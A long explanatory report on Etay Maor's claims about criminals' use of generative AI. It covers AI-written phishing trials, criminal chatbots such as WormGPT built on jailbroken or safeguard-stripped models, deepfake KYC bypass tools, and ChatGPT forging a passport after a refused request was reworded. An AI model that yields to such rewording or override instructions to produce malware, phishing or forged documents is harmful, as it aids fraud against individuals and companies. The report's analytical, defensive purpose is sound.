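# Etay Maor on how attackers use generative AI

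## Maor's work and first account of AI-assisted attacks, 2021–2023

Etay Maor is a cybersecurity researcher who studies how criminals break into companies and the tools they use. He is vice president of threat intelligence at Cato Networks, which sells cloud-based network security, and a founding member of its research team, Cato CTRL. Since 2021 he has spoken and written regularly about criminal use of generative AI, systems that produce text, code, images or speech on request. He warned early about deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered videos, images or voices that pass for a real person. He later reported that criminals were disappointed in the chatbots marketed to them, such as WormGPT, and then argued that AI lets people without technical skill attack companies. People still disagree about how much of this is a real change in cybercrime and how much is hype.

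Maor managed malware research and intelligence teams at RSA Security, according to his staff biography, Cato Networks' *Etay Maor*. He then created and led breach-response training at Trusteer, a security firm that IBM bought. He was chief security officer of IntSights, an intelligence company now owned by Rapid7, before joining Cato in 2021. He holds a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in counterterrorism and cyber-terrorism, and Boston College's *Faculty Directory* lists him as an adjunct professor of cybersecurity.

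Maor's field, threat intelligence, means gathering information about threat actors (people or groups that prepare or carry out attacks) so that defenders know what to expect. Much of the work is reading criminals' posts on closed forums and Telegram channels, and sellers' advertisements for malware or stolen passwords. Two examples date from the first months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI* describes a forum user who published code, written with ChatGPT's help, for a dark-web marketplace. *I, Chatbot*, by the intelligence firm Recorded Future, reports that people were sharing "buggy but functional malware" within days of the launch, though nothing as serious as ransomware. Cato Networks also draws on traffic records from the more than 2,200 companies that use its network.

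Forum posts are good evidence of what interests criminals but rather weak evidence of what works, because sellers have every reason to exaggerate. Security companies also have reason, to a lesser degree, to exaggerate the dangers their products guard against.

### The 2021 interview on deepfakes

Maor gave his early view of deepfakes in 2021 on The CyberWire's podcast "Hacking Humans", in the episode *Sometimes, deepfake victims don't want to be convinced it is fake*. He said deepfakes were not yet as widespread as phishing or malware but had become far easier to make. They no longer required programming knowledge, and voices were easier to fake than video. Five minutes of recorded speech was enough to fake a voice, he said. Almost everyone has that much online, and an attacker could get the rest by calling the target with a paid survey, a form of social engineering (deceiving people to get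 access or money).

His best example was a fraud in which someone imitated a manager's voice and got an employee to move money out of company accounts. He put the loss at $200,000 or $300,000. He also mentioned a mother who had supposedly faked a video of a cheerleading team and a fake video presented to the Dutch parliament, though other reporting has cast doubt on whether either involved a deepfake. For the overall trend, he relied on an FBI warning that deepfake attacks were 12 to 18 months away.

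Maor described the "liar's dividend," in which someone caught on a real video can say it is fake because people know that deepfakes exist. He also said that many victims do not want to be convinced that a clip is fake. A person who already believes a conspiracy theory will take a fabricated clip as proof, and pointing out the forgery may not change their mind. Maor noted that real footage can mislead people in the same way. He cited a clip of a women's soccer team whose players seemed to be disrespecting the national anthem until someone supplied the missing context.

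Maor also made a forecast about GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers prompts in writing or code. He imagined an attacker using it to analyze a target's social media and work out the best way to open a conversation. Combined with a deepfake, the model could then carry on the conversation without a human. He presented this as speculation. "I don't like to spread FUD," he told the host, using the security industry's abbreviation for fear, uncertainty and doubt, before pointing again to the FBI's warning.

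The podcast's co-host, Joe Carrigan of Johns Hopkins University, added early evidence from a group he thought came from Singapore. The group had used GPT-3 to write phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password, and these had worked better than the emails its members wrote themselves. The members had tested the emails on people they knew and wanted more study before drawing conclusions.

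### ChatGPT for attackers and defenders

ChatGPT gave anyone with a browser access to a much better language model. In April 2023 Maor wrote a column about it, *ChatGPT's Cybersecurity Implications*, for the credit-union trade publication CU Times. He argued that criminals could use the chatbot to write "flawless" phishing emails in many languages and to imitate a particular executive's style. He also expected it to help them search code for weaknesses and produce endless variants of the same malware, which antivirus software would struggle to recognize. He listed about as many uses for defenders, including debugging, reading through logs after an attack and easing the shortage of skilled staff. He added that ChatGPT was a conversational chatbot and wasn't designed for attack or defense.

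Maor also covered both attack and defense in *Offensive And Defensive AI*, a 2023 online class he gave with Sam Curry of Cybereason and Ofer Maor of Mitiga, both security companies. According to its description, the class would show how ChatGPT could help at each stage of a break-in, and then how security teams could use it. The description also mentions that criminals were already discussing ChatGPT on underground Russian forums, but it doesn't name the forums or include what came of the discussions.

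On November 7, 2023, the cybersecurity news site The Hacker News published an article drawn from the class. Vulners' *Offensive and Defensive AI* reproduces it. The article quotes Maor only three times, so the rest may not be his opinion. He says that ChatGPT has guardrails, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, but that people can get around them by "social engineering" the AI. (An input that does this is usually called a jailbreak.) He also says that ChatGPT "lowers the bar, in a good sense" for defenders and newcomers to security, and that people need to learn how to use these tools because progress won't stop.

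The article itself makes the stronger statement that ChatGPT "makes it easier for people looking to enter the world of cybercrime". Its own examples are phishing emails in many languages and writing styles, information about known weaknesses, and a file-stealing script that it calls imperfect but "a good start" for a beginner. The article also warns that ChatGPT makes things up. When asked for five-letter words beginning with B and ending in KE, the chatbot offered "Bike", which has four letters.

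All of this shows what ChatGPT would produce for experienced security professionals who knew what to ask for and could tell a good answer from a bad one. A small experiment that summer examined whether a beginner could do anything with such answers.

### Testing the claim about skill

In June 2023 researchers gave four people a week of hacking puzzles and published the results in *Hacking with AI*, a report from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). Three of the four had never written code, and the fourth had three years' experience. They worked through two sets of online "wargames", which teach the basics of penetration testing (breaking into a system with permission, to find its weaknesses). One set involved finding hidden files on a remote server, and the other involved extracting protected information from a website. On each level a participant used either ChatGPT,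 then running GPT-3.5, or Google Search and other web pages. The researchers recorded how long each level took, how hard the participant found it and what they said about the tool.

ChatGPT was useful for small, well-defined jobs. When participants needed a command to find text in many files, asking ChatGPT was much faster than searching for the answer, and several liked being able to ask what the command did. One said they made progress considerably faster after learning how to use ChatGPT.

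ChatGPT helped less as the puzzles became more open-ended and more like real hacking. It tended to refuse broad questions about gaining extra privileges on a system. Participants often got past refusals by rewording the question, but they had to know roughly what they were looking for. Wrong answers did more damage than refusals. In one puzzle, participants had to undo a series of encryption steps, and ChatGPT repeatedly gave them code that reversed the steps in the wrong order. Another time, it returned a reversed string of 30 characters with only 25 in the right place. The beginning and end were correct, so the mistake was easy to miss. One participant, misled by an incorrect value, spent more than an hour on the wrong approach and described ChatGPT's friendliness as "a false comfort".

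DFRLab concluded that ChatGPT was not ready to guide novice hackers through unfamiliar systems, though it could help them write simple commands and code faster. The experiment had only four participants, too few for statistical conclusions, and this version of ChatGPT could not run the code it wrote. Later versions can run code, which removes one of the main ways the participants went wrong. The experiment is a reasonable check on claims made in 2023, but it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with a current model.

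The rest of the report makes a point that has held up better, which is that a lack of code often wasn't what kept would-be criminals from committing crimes. People who got ChatGPT to produce ransomware generally did so by breaking the job into harmless-looking pieces, so they had to understand ransomware already. A criminal who doesn't understand it can buy it ready-made. The report also treats malware that keeps changing its form as less of a threat than Maor's column does, because modern defenses look at more than a program's signature.

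### Testing the claim about phishing

Phishing is easier to test, because researchers can send emails and count the clicks. In 2023, people still wrote more effective phishing emails than AI did. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested emails from GPT-4 against emails that people designed using a set of rules about persuasion, with 112 participants. The GPT-4 emails reached click rates of up to 44% and the human ones up to 79%, according to a later review of the research in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026).

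By the end of 2024 the gap had closed, at least in one small trial. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues built a tool that does roughly the first half of what Maor had imagined in 2021. It searches the web for a person, writes a profile and composes a phishing email tailored to that person (spear phishing). The tool's profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, and in 4% it had found the wrong person. The researchers divided 101 people, mostly students and others around universities, into four groups of about 25. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same click rates.

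Czybik and colleagues then ran a far larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular security training. Their system started with only an email address, read the first five search results, built a profile and wrote a message. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personal emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and other employees received one of two generic emails.

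| Kind of email | Clicks in Heiding and colleagues (101 people) | Clicks in Czybik and colleagues (7,741 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, human-written | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, LLM-written | not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, human-written | 54% | 24.2% |
| Personalized by an LLM | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalized by an LLM, with human edits | 56% | not tested |

In the studies, targeted emails worked better than generic ones. The results differ on whether an LLM targets people as well as a human expert does, probably because the human experts worked differently in each study. In the smaller trial, the experts wrote a single email about research jobs and sent it to everyone in their group, while the AI wrote a new one for each person. Matching that email is less impressive than matching an expert who has looked up each target. The groups were also so small that one person's click changes the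 result by about four percentage points.

The larger trial probably understates what AI can do. It used small open models on a single graphics card, while Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading commercial model at the time. The university had warned its staff to expect phishing, while the American participants thought they had signed up for a study of marketing emails. The American participants had also told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field, so the tool already had that information when it started.

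Czybik and colleagues say that personalization by an LLM almost triples the click rate. Personalization did help, but part of that difference comes from who was in which group. Only people with some public trace online could receive a personalized email, whereas most of those who got a generic one had no such trace. In control groups of about 100 people who did have one, generic emails drew clicks from between 3.3% and 7.6%. The people with the most information online were the least likely to fall for the personalized emails, apparently because the models turned long profiles into vaguer messages.

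Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 senior volunteers in California. Twelve of them (11%) clicked on at least one email. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, which may have made them careful. Nobody received a human-written email for comparison, so the trial shows that AI-written phishing works on some older people, but not that AI made it more effective.

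None of these trials continued after the target clicked, so they did not test the second half of Maor's forecast, in which the machine keeps the conversation going. Some researchers avoid deceiving real targets at all, for ethical reasons. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), for example, had volunteers rate how suspicious AI-written and real phishing emails looked.

It is much clearer that AI made phishing cheaper than that it made phishing more persuasive. Heiding and colleagues took about 34 minutes to research a target and write an email by hand, while their tool did the same work for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues paid less than three cents per email, and each took 45 seconds. A skilled person may still write a better email, but no criminal group can have one research and write to thousands of strangers. Maor's 2023 claim about language and style fits these results well, since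 his point was that good phishing had become easy to produce. But "flawless" was too strong, given that nine in ten of the university employees who got a personalized email did not click.

His claim that the same tools help defenders has some support too. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check 381 emails, and it caught 97.25% of the phishing without flagging a legitimate message. But only 18 of the emails were legitimate, too few to estimate how often such a filter would block real mail. The German university's commercial spam filter and threat-management system did far worse, flagging one of the 3,949 phishing emails that the researchers ran through them.

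## Criminal chatbots from WormGPT to its successors, 2023–2025

ChatGPT's refusals frustrated criminals, and by mid-2023 several sellers were offering chatbots that supposedly never refused. Prices ranged from less than a dollar for 50 messages to €5,000 for a private installation. The best-known chatbot was WormGPT, which Maor used in 2024 as his main example of criminals' disappointment with AI.

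### WormGPT and FraudGPT

A seller called "Last" announced WormGPT in March 2023 on Hack Forums, a large English-language hacking forum, and released it that June. *Hype vs. Reality*, an August 2023 report by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, lists the price as €100 a month or €550 a year, and €5,000 for a private installation. Last promised customers they could do "all sorts of illegal stuff" anonymously and from home. He also insisted that WormGPT was its own system, not a jailbreak of ChatGPT.

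On August 8, 2023, the investigative reporter Brian Krebs identified Last on his website, Krebs on Security (2023), as Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Krebs had traced old usernames to an Instagram account. Morais told him that about 200 people had paid for WormGPT and that he was now trying to make it respectable. It already blocked some subjects, including ransomware and financial crime. Yet in late July, Last was still telling forum users that WormGPT could write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

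WormGPT closed the day Krebs's article came out. Last blamed the media attention. He added that WormGPT was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that anyone could do as well with a well-known jailbreak, according to *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs*, a November 2023 study by the security company Sophos.

Some WormGPT customers probably got nothing for their money. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, traced 84 payments, worth $28,325 in total, to two of WormGPT's cryptocurrency addresses. The last arrived on September 12, five weeks after WormGPT closed. The researchers paid for WormGPT but never received access, and they found other buyers with the same complaint.

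FraudGPT was even more doubtful. In July 2023 a Telegram channel advertised an unnamed AI service for writing malicious code and building phishing sites, and claimed it had more than 3,000 successful users. Within days the channel was selling four named products, including FraudGPT at $90 a month, but by August it had removed them all. Sancho and Ciancaglini thought it very unlikely that one group had built four language models at once. They found promotional videos for FraudGPT but no proof that it worked. Lin and colleagues also paid for FraudGPT and again received nothing.

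### Maor's March 2024 post

In *WANTED*, a post on Cato's blog seven months after WormGPT closed, Maor (2024) argued that the press had overrated such tools. Criminals usually adopt new technology early, he wrote, as they did with cryptocurrency and tools for hiding their identity. They had been excited about LLMs too, but "reality set in very quickly."

Maor gave two pieces of evidence for this. One was a discussion on an underground Russian forum, which Cato had reported earlier, where participants concluded that LLMs were years away from practical use in attacks. The other was WormGPT, whose buyers, Maor wrote, found it was just a ChatGPT bot with the restrictions and hallucinations (confident false answers) they already knew. This is fairly thin evidence for a claim about criminals in general, since Maor didn't say how many buyers had complained.

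The reason for the post, though, was a job advertisement on a closed Telegram channel, where a Russian threat actor was recruiting people with a background in machine learning to build an AI tool called xGPT. Maor took it seriously partly because the advertiser had already sold credentials and access to US government bodies, banks and mobile networks. The advertiser also seemed to Maor to want to develop something new, not just connect to an existing LLM.

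Maor doubted that a criminal group could train its own LLM, which takes companies years. He thought the group might instead use GPTs, the customizable versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI had recently introduced. A criminal could give a GPT reference files about malware and instructions meant to override OpenAI's restrictions, then sell access to it.

That would make xGPT less of a departure than Maor had suggested, because it would still be a customized version of ChatGPT. The guess was still sensible. During 2023, Lin and colleagues found 198 chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages. Both sites are public and let people customize existing models.

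xGPT seems to have gone nowhere, at least under that name. In June 2025 Maor's colleague Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, listed eight criminal chatbots that had followed WormGPT, and xGPT was not one of them. Simonovich did mention that criminals were recruiting AI experts to build their own models. The advertiser may have given up, changed the name or kept the tool private.

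### What WormGPT ran on

Maor described WormGPT as a ChatGPT bot, but its author, Morais, told Krebs that it had used GPT-J 6B since its launch. GPT-J is an open model, unrelated to OpenAI, that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021 for anyone to download and modify for free. Sancho and Ciancaglini accepted Morais's account and called WormGPT "most likely the only example" of a real custom LLM on Hack Forums. Simonovich also wrote that the original ran on GPT-J, without mentioning that Maor had said otherwise.

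Nobody outside the project seems to have checked Morais's claim that WormGPT ran on a model of his own. Lin and colleagues identified the models behind several rival products by reading their code or watching their network traffic, but they never received WormGPT. Morais had a reason to make the claim, since his customers could jailbreak ChatGPT for free, but he apparently repeated it when he had nothing left to sell. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reproduces a closing statement that gives GPT-J 6B as the model. The product's name has been removed, but the statement closely matches a shorter one that Sophos quoted. The restrictions that annoyed buyers don't prove that they were using ChatGPT, because Morais had added some of his own.

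GPT-J is therefore the more likely answer, but Maor's larger point still holds. GPT-J was older and weaker than the models behind ChatGPT, so anyone hoping for something better than ChatGPT would have been disappointed in either case. Morais told Krebs that WormGPT was no different from "any other uncensored AI."

### What criminals wrote on their forums

Larger studies of criminal forums mostly support Maor's view. Sophos's November 2023 study covered two fairly professional Russian-language forums, Exploit and XSS, and two English-language forums that attract more beginners, Breach Forums and Hack Forums. On two of the four forums, Sophos found fewer than 100 posts about AI, but almost 1,000 about cryptocurrency over a comparable period. Many users thought LLMs were overrated or no good for writing malware, and some accused the sellers of criminal chatbots of running scams.

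The more professional criminals tended to discuss what AI might do one day. Beginners were keener to try it, but often couldn't get past the refusals or understand the errors in the code, much like the novices in DFRLab's experiment. The administrator of XSS set up a ChatGPT-based bot for members, but it refused to help them write malware.

Little had changed a year later. Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* lists only three new criminal chatbots, one of which had a broken download link. The researchers saw a few criminals using AI for spam and for sifting through large amounts of data, but found no one using it to develop new malware or exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). They cautioned that the handful of forums they studied can't represent all of cybercrime.

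Trend Micro's researchers came to similar conclusions, though they didn't say how many posts they had read. In 2023 they found malware developers using ChatGPT much as other programmers did, to write pieces of code faster. Eight months later, Ciancaglini and Sancho reported in *Back to the Hype* that criminals seemed to have stopped trying to train their own models and were selling jailbroken access to existing ones. They attributed this to cost, because criminals adopt a new tool when it pays better than what they already have, and jailbreaking a model is far cheaper than training one. The same reasoning makes it less likely that xGPT was ever a new model.

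Their 2023 report also contains a much stronger claim, that the bar to becoming a cybercriminal "has been tremendously lowered" because anyone can now create malware without knowing how to code. Their evidence, mostly examples of developers saving time and sellers making promises, doesn't really show this. They also begin the report by denying that AI had disrupted the criminal underground.

Hughes and colleagues collected by far the most material: 97,895 underground forum threads from November 2022 to December 2025, found by searching for terms related to AI. They read 3,203 of them closely. Many people asked for free access to criminal chatbots, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that anyone had used one successfully to learn hacking or build working tools. Discussion of these products declined from early 2024 as users turned to jailbreaking mainstream models. By the end of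 2024, users were complaining that jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually stopped working within days. Hughes and colleagues took this as a sign that guardrails were having some effect.

Forum posts can miss successful criminals, who have little reason to share a method that makes money. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that sellers would have advertised real successes and that users would have gained status from demonstrating them. That argument is good for the ordinary forums they studied but much weaker for organized crime groups and government hackers, which they left out.

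Lin and colleagues searched 13,353 listings on nine criminal marketplaces and forums, found 14 chatbot services and obtained nine of them. They then tested each service with 31 malicious requests, making each request three times. Two services, DarkGPT and EscapeGPT, did well at producing code that compiled and that antivirus scanners didn't flag. Another, WolfGPT, wrote readable phishing emails that got past a spam filter.

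The requests may have shown the products at their best, because they came from the sellers' advertisements and demonstrations. Code that passes a scan also won't necessarily get an attacker into a company. But some buyers received a chatbot that did roughly what the seller had promised, so WormGPT is a poor guide to the whole market.

These working services depended heavily on OpenAI. Lin and colleagues could directly identify the models behind four of them, and all four used OpenAI models. When OpenAI retired two older models in January 2024, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working.

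### Misuse and abuse

Maor made a similar assessment in a 2024 SecurityWeek column, *AI Models in Cybersecurity: From Misuse to Abuse*. He wrote that criminal use of AI was still "at nascent stage" despite the media hype, and again mentioned that people had ridiculed WormGPT as a cheap connector to ChatGPT.

The column separates two kinds of threat, which Maor calls misuse and abuse. Misuse is when criminals use AI as a tool against ordinary targets. Most of his examples of misuse, such as phishing emails and new variants of old malware, also appear in his 2023 column on ChatGPT, but he adds deepfakes. Abuse is when attackers target the AI system itself. They might, for example, use prompt injection, hiding an instruction inside malware to make an AI tool misclassify it. Maor also lists attacks on a model's training data, its servers and the other software connected to it.

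The distinction is useful because the two threats grow for different reasons. Misuse depends on how useful AI is to criminals, while abuse depends more on how many companies put AI into their own systems. Abuse could therefore become a serious problem even if criminal chatbots were worthless. It had apparently not reached the ordinary forums by the end of 2025, when Hughes and colleagues found almost no practical discussion there about attacking companies' AI systems.

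Maor was less skeptical of WormGPT's competitors. He wrote that criminals had begun creating "their own private and uncensored models" and gave WolfGPT and FraudGPT as examples. But Lin and colleagues reported that WolfGPT relied on OpenAI, and Ciancaglini and Sancho thought FraudGPT might be a scam.

### The 2025 variants

After the original WormGPT shut down, Simonovich found two newer chatbots using its name, both advertised on BreachForums. A user called "xzin0vich" announced one in October 2024, and its Telegram channel had about 7,500 members. A user called "keanu" advertised the other in February 2025. Simonovich's team got into both chatbots, and each produced a phishing email and a script to collect passwords from a Windows computer when asked.

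Cato CTRL then found that Keanu's version ran on Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and that xzin0vich's ran on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. Both sellers had added instructions meant to remove the model's safeguards, and xzin0vich may also have trained Mixtral further. The team got most of its evidence by questioning the chatbots, which can be wrong about themselves. For xzin0vich's version, it also obtained the seller's hidden instructions, which included Mixtral's name, and technical details that matched Mixtral's design.

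Simonovich concluded that the variants were "not bespoke models built from the ground up." The same was true of Nytheon AI, a larger criminal service that Simonovich described that month in *Uncovering Nytheon AI* (2025). Its operators had gathered several open models, including ones from Meta and Google, and removed the safeguards from most of them. Simonovich noted that training a comparable model from scratch could cost tens of millions of dollars. Maor was therefore right in 2024 to expect criminals to adapt existing models, although these sellers didn't use the OpenAI feature he had in mind.

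In 2024 Maor had also said that WormGPT wasn't much use, but the 2025 findings support that claim less well. A relabelled chatbot is about as good as the model underneath, and Grok and Mixtral were far more capable than GPT-J. A seller can also switch to a better model whenever one comes out. Buyers who were right to feel cheated in 2023 might have been fairly satisfied two years later. However, Simonovich didn't report whether the password script worked or whether the email would have fooled anyone, so the test shows that the new chatbots would comply but not how much they would help a criminal.

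Other companies also saw a busier market by then. Google reported that the underground market for AI tools had "matured in 2025" and was making it easier for less sophisticated criminals to get started. Rapid7 described subscriptions and private support channels in 2026, though it too found that most services didn't seem to rely on original models. Hughes and colleagues, whose main sample covers the same year, still found that novices got little out of AI. These accounts can be reconciled because Google and Rapid7 mainly described what was for sale, while Hughes and colleagues looked at what buyers said about it.

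Criminals had less and less need for a special chatbot. When Hughes and colleagues extended their study to July 2026, they found forum users adopting Anthropic's Claude in large numbers, mostly for ordinary programming. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Maor had become more worried by then. In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, Maor (2026) described a Russian-speaking seller who had built a commercial attack tool on publicly available models, and called this "the leading edge of a broader trend."

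## Deepfakes and forged identity documents, 2024–2026

Maor thought criminals had done much better with deepfakes than with chatbots. His main example was ProKYC, a tool for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges in the names of people who don't exist.

A bank or exchange must verify a new customer's identity before opening an account, a step known as a Know Your Customer (KYC) check. Many companies now do this online. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes the two usual parts of a remote check. Software examines a picture of the applicant's passport or other ID, then compares the face on it with a selfie or short video. Some checks also ask the applicant to blink or turn their head to show that they are a live person. An applicant with a forged passport therefore also needs a matching face, which for some checks must move.

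Criminals want verified accounts mainly to move stolen money and take out loans they won't repay. Opening an account in an invented name also helps them, because investigators who trace the money find a customer who never existed.

### ProKYC

Maor (2024) reported in *Cato CTRL Threat Research* that the tool ProKYC supplied both a forged identity document and an AI-generated face. The seller's demonstration video shows the face on a forged Australian passport, then a clip of the same face turning left and right. The user submits the passport to the exchange Bybit, and the tool substitutes the clip for the computer's camera feed. A couple of minutes later, Bybit confirms that the account is verified. The price was under $500, according to *Demo Shows How They’re Deepfaking KYC Checks* on the fraud blog FrankonFraud.

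Maor compared ProKYC with the scanned forgeries that fraudsters had long bought on the dark web. The quality of those scans depended on the seller, and he thought some would fail a modern check. They also didn't help when an exchange asked to see the applicant's face. ProKYC produced a good forgery in seconds, without the fraudster having to hire a forger.

Maor noticed flaws in the demonstration clip, including a problem with one eye and a glitch at the end, but expected facial recognition systems to ignore them. A system strict enough to reject every glitch would also reject honest customers with slow internet connections, while a lax one would let fraud through. He suggested that a person review suspicious cases, such as videos with mismatched eye and lip movements, and wrote that unusually high picture quality could also be a warning sign.

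Companies facing this dilemma can do more than judge the face more strictly or more loosely. The World Economic Forum recommends checking whether the video comes from a real camera and asking for movements in a random order, which a prepared clip can't follow. Neither measure requires rejecting blurry pictures.

The evidence that ProKYC worked is weaker than Maor's post suggests. The demonstration was an advertisement, and Maor didn't report testing the tool himself or asking Bybit about it. He wrote that criminals had given it positive feedback but quoted none of them. FrankonFraud was more careful, saying the tool had broad implications "if it works". A video of a completed check is better evidence than the promises WormGPT's seller made, but a seller can stage or edit a video.

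Others left out some of that uncertainty when they repeated the story. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 819* describes the fraud as alleged and lists Cato's post as its only report. But the OECD's *Deepfake Tool ProKYC Exploited for Crypto Exchange Fraud* (2024), a partly AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, treats the tool as having "directly led to financial harm," although Maor hadn't identified any victim or loss.

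Maor cited figures from AARP, an organization for older Americans, on new-account fraud, in which someone opens an account under a false identity. It cost $5.3 billion in the United States in 2023, up from $3.9 billion in 2022. These figures do not show how much criminals stole with deepfakes, because they include cases where a criminal needed only stolen personal details. They also end in 2023, the year before Cato reported on ProKYC.

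In a broader review for a 2026 report, World Economic Forum researchers examined 17 face-swapping tools and eight tools for replacing a camera's picture, all collected between July 2024 and April 2025. Few looked capable of beating a good check. Only five of the 17 face-swapping tools could work in real time, and only three of those could also send the result into a live check. Most of the camera tools had trouble responding to random instructions at the right moment. The researchers relied largely on the tools' own documentation, so they may have missed exaggerated claims and hidden abilities. They expected the tools to improve quickly.

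Sellers were advertising better deepfake tools by 2026. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Tools Bypass KYC, Fueling Financial Fraud in Crypto and Banking* (2026) describes a seller called Jinkusu, whose tool supposedly changes a user's face and voice in real time, whereas ProKYC's demonstration had used a clip prepared in advance.

### Criminals' experience with deepfakes

Maor ended his ProKYC post by writing that "AI is heavily hyped in the media" but that criminals had been perfecting their use of deepfakes "for quite some time." He gave no earlier cases, although police in Hong Kong had already found one.

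In 2023 police arrested six people who had allegedly used stolen identity cards to open 54 bank accounts since September 2022. When a bank required a face check, the group used a face-swapping program, according to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program*. The case supports Maor's point that criminals started early. It is less clear that they had perfected the technique, because lenders approved only four of the group's loan applications, out of as many as 90.

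Later groups seem to have had more success with banks. In April 2025 Hong Kong police arrested eight people accused of making 44 bank account applications with at least 21 lost identity cards. Thirty applications succeeded, according to a South China Morning Post article in the AI Incident Database's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* (2025). The group allegedly used the accounts to take out loans and make card purchases totaling HK$860,000, and to launder more than HK$1.2 million. That October, TVB News' *Criminal syndicate forge ID cards with AI to open bank accounts* (2025) reported 22 arrests over another scheme, in which 19 of 23 applications had succeeded.

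The April case also shows that some of these frauds needed little AI. The group used AI to merge a member's face with the cardholder's in half of the 30 successful applications, and simply put the member's photo on the card in the rest. Weak checks probably mattered at least as much as good deepfakes. Experts interviewed by Ma in *Hong Kong banks urged to use government platform to combat deepfake applications* blamed the banks' reliance on photos and their inability to verify applicants' personal data. That would explain why these groups did so well even though the World Economic Forum's researchers doubted that most tools could beat a modern check.

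In a Dutch court case, prosecutors said a man opened 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO with other people's identity documents and altered pictures of his own face, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Some of the documents came from people who had sent a copy of their ID when answering an advertisement for a flat. The bank noticed only when an application combined a woman's ID with a man's selfie. The man said he knew nothing about the deepfakes and had taken the pictures for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos.

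In June 2026 an Amsterdam court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. The Dutch news site Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026) puts the number of accounts at 47. Drimble's *OM verdenkt man van oplichting bank met deepfakes* (2026) reports that Dutch prosecutors suspect a second man, arrested in October, of defrauding a bank with deepfakes and forged documents.

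These cases are much stronger evidence than a seller's video. Police learn only about the groups that get caught, though, so the success rates in Hong Kong may not be typical. The Dutch and Hong Kong groups used real people's documents, most of them lost or stolen. It is harder to find proof that criminals regularly open accounts for wholly invented customers, as in the ProKYC demonstration.

In Vietnam, criminals used deepfakes on existing bank accounts. A ring paid local people to open accounts and record 30-second videos of their faces, according to Biometric Update. It then made AI versions of the faces to pass the scan that Vietnamese banks require for larger transfers. Police said in 2025 that the ring had laundered about $39 million. The account holders were real people with genuine documents, so a better check when they opened their accounts might not have stopped the fraud.

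### A fake passport from ChatGPT

In March 2025 OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT that was far better at rendering text than earlier ones, and within a week it was free to everyone. On April 14, Maor (2025) reported in *Cato CTRL Threat Research* that the generator could produce a fake passport in minutes.

Maor uploaded a scan of his own passport and asked ChatGPT to alter it. ChatGPT refused at first, on privacy and legal grounds. After Maor described the document as something harmless, ChatGPT changed the name and replaced his photo with a photo of his colleague Simonovich. Maor called the result convincing and pointed to the realistic placement of the stamps.

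Maor showed that someone with no technical skill could get around the refusal by rewording the request. This is itself a jailbreak, although he wrote that "no jailbreak is required." He argued that forgers once needed Photoshop and contacts in the criminal underground, but a beginner could now make documents for opening accounts, taking over someone's phone number or making false insurance claims.

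Maor didn't test the ChatGPT passport against a KYC check. Six months earlier, he had written that scanned forgeries might fail modern checks and were useless against a face test. A passport picture from ChatGPT is also useless against a face test, and it may fail modern checks too. ChatGPT helps criminals by making the old kind of forgery faster and nearly free, but it doesn't replace a tool like ProKYC.

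Maor wasn't the first to show this. Eight days earlier, Paganini (2025), in *Expert used ChatGPT-4o to create a replica of his passport*, described an experiment by Borys Musielak, a Polish researcher. Musielak copied his own passport in five minutes and wrote that most automated KYC systems "would likely accept" the copy. The article's full headline describes this as "bypassing KYC", but in the experiment it reports, Musielak only made the image and didn't test it on a KYC system.

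OpenAI doesn't seem to have responded publicly to Maor's post. Asked earlier about fake receipts that users were making with the same image generator, a spokesperson told TechRadar, for its article *ChatGPT is now really good at faking receipts*, that the company monitored the images people made and acted against violations of its policies. Every image also carried metadata, hidden information in the file, marking it as AI-generated. TechRadar objected that anyone can remove this with one click. The metadata might help a bank catch a careless forger, but its absence doesn't prove that a document is real.

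Suspected North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to draft a fake South Korean military identity card, according to research by the security company Genians that Fortune (2025) reported. They used the card to make a phishing message more believable. Such a forgery has to convince only the person who opens the message, so it can be of much lower quality than one meant for a bank.

### How common is deepfake fraud?

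The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), an annual count of internet crime complaints, had a section on AI for the first time. Americans filed 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. Those losses were about 4% of the total from all complaints.

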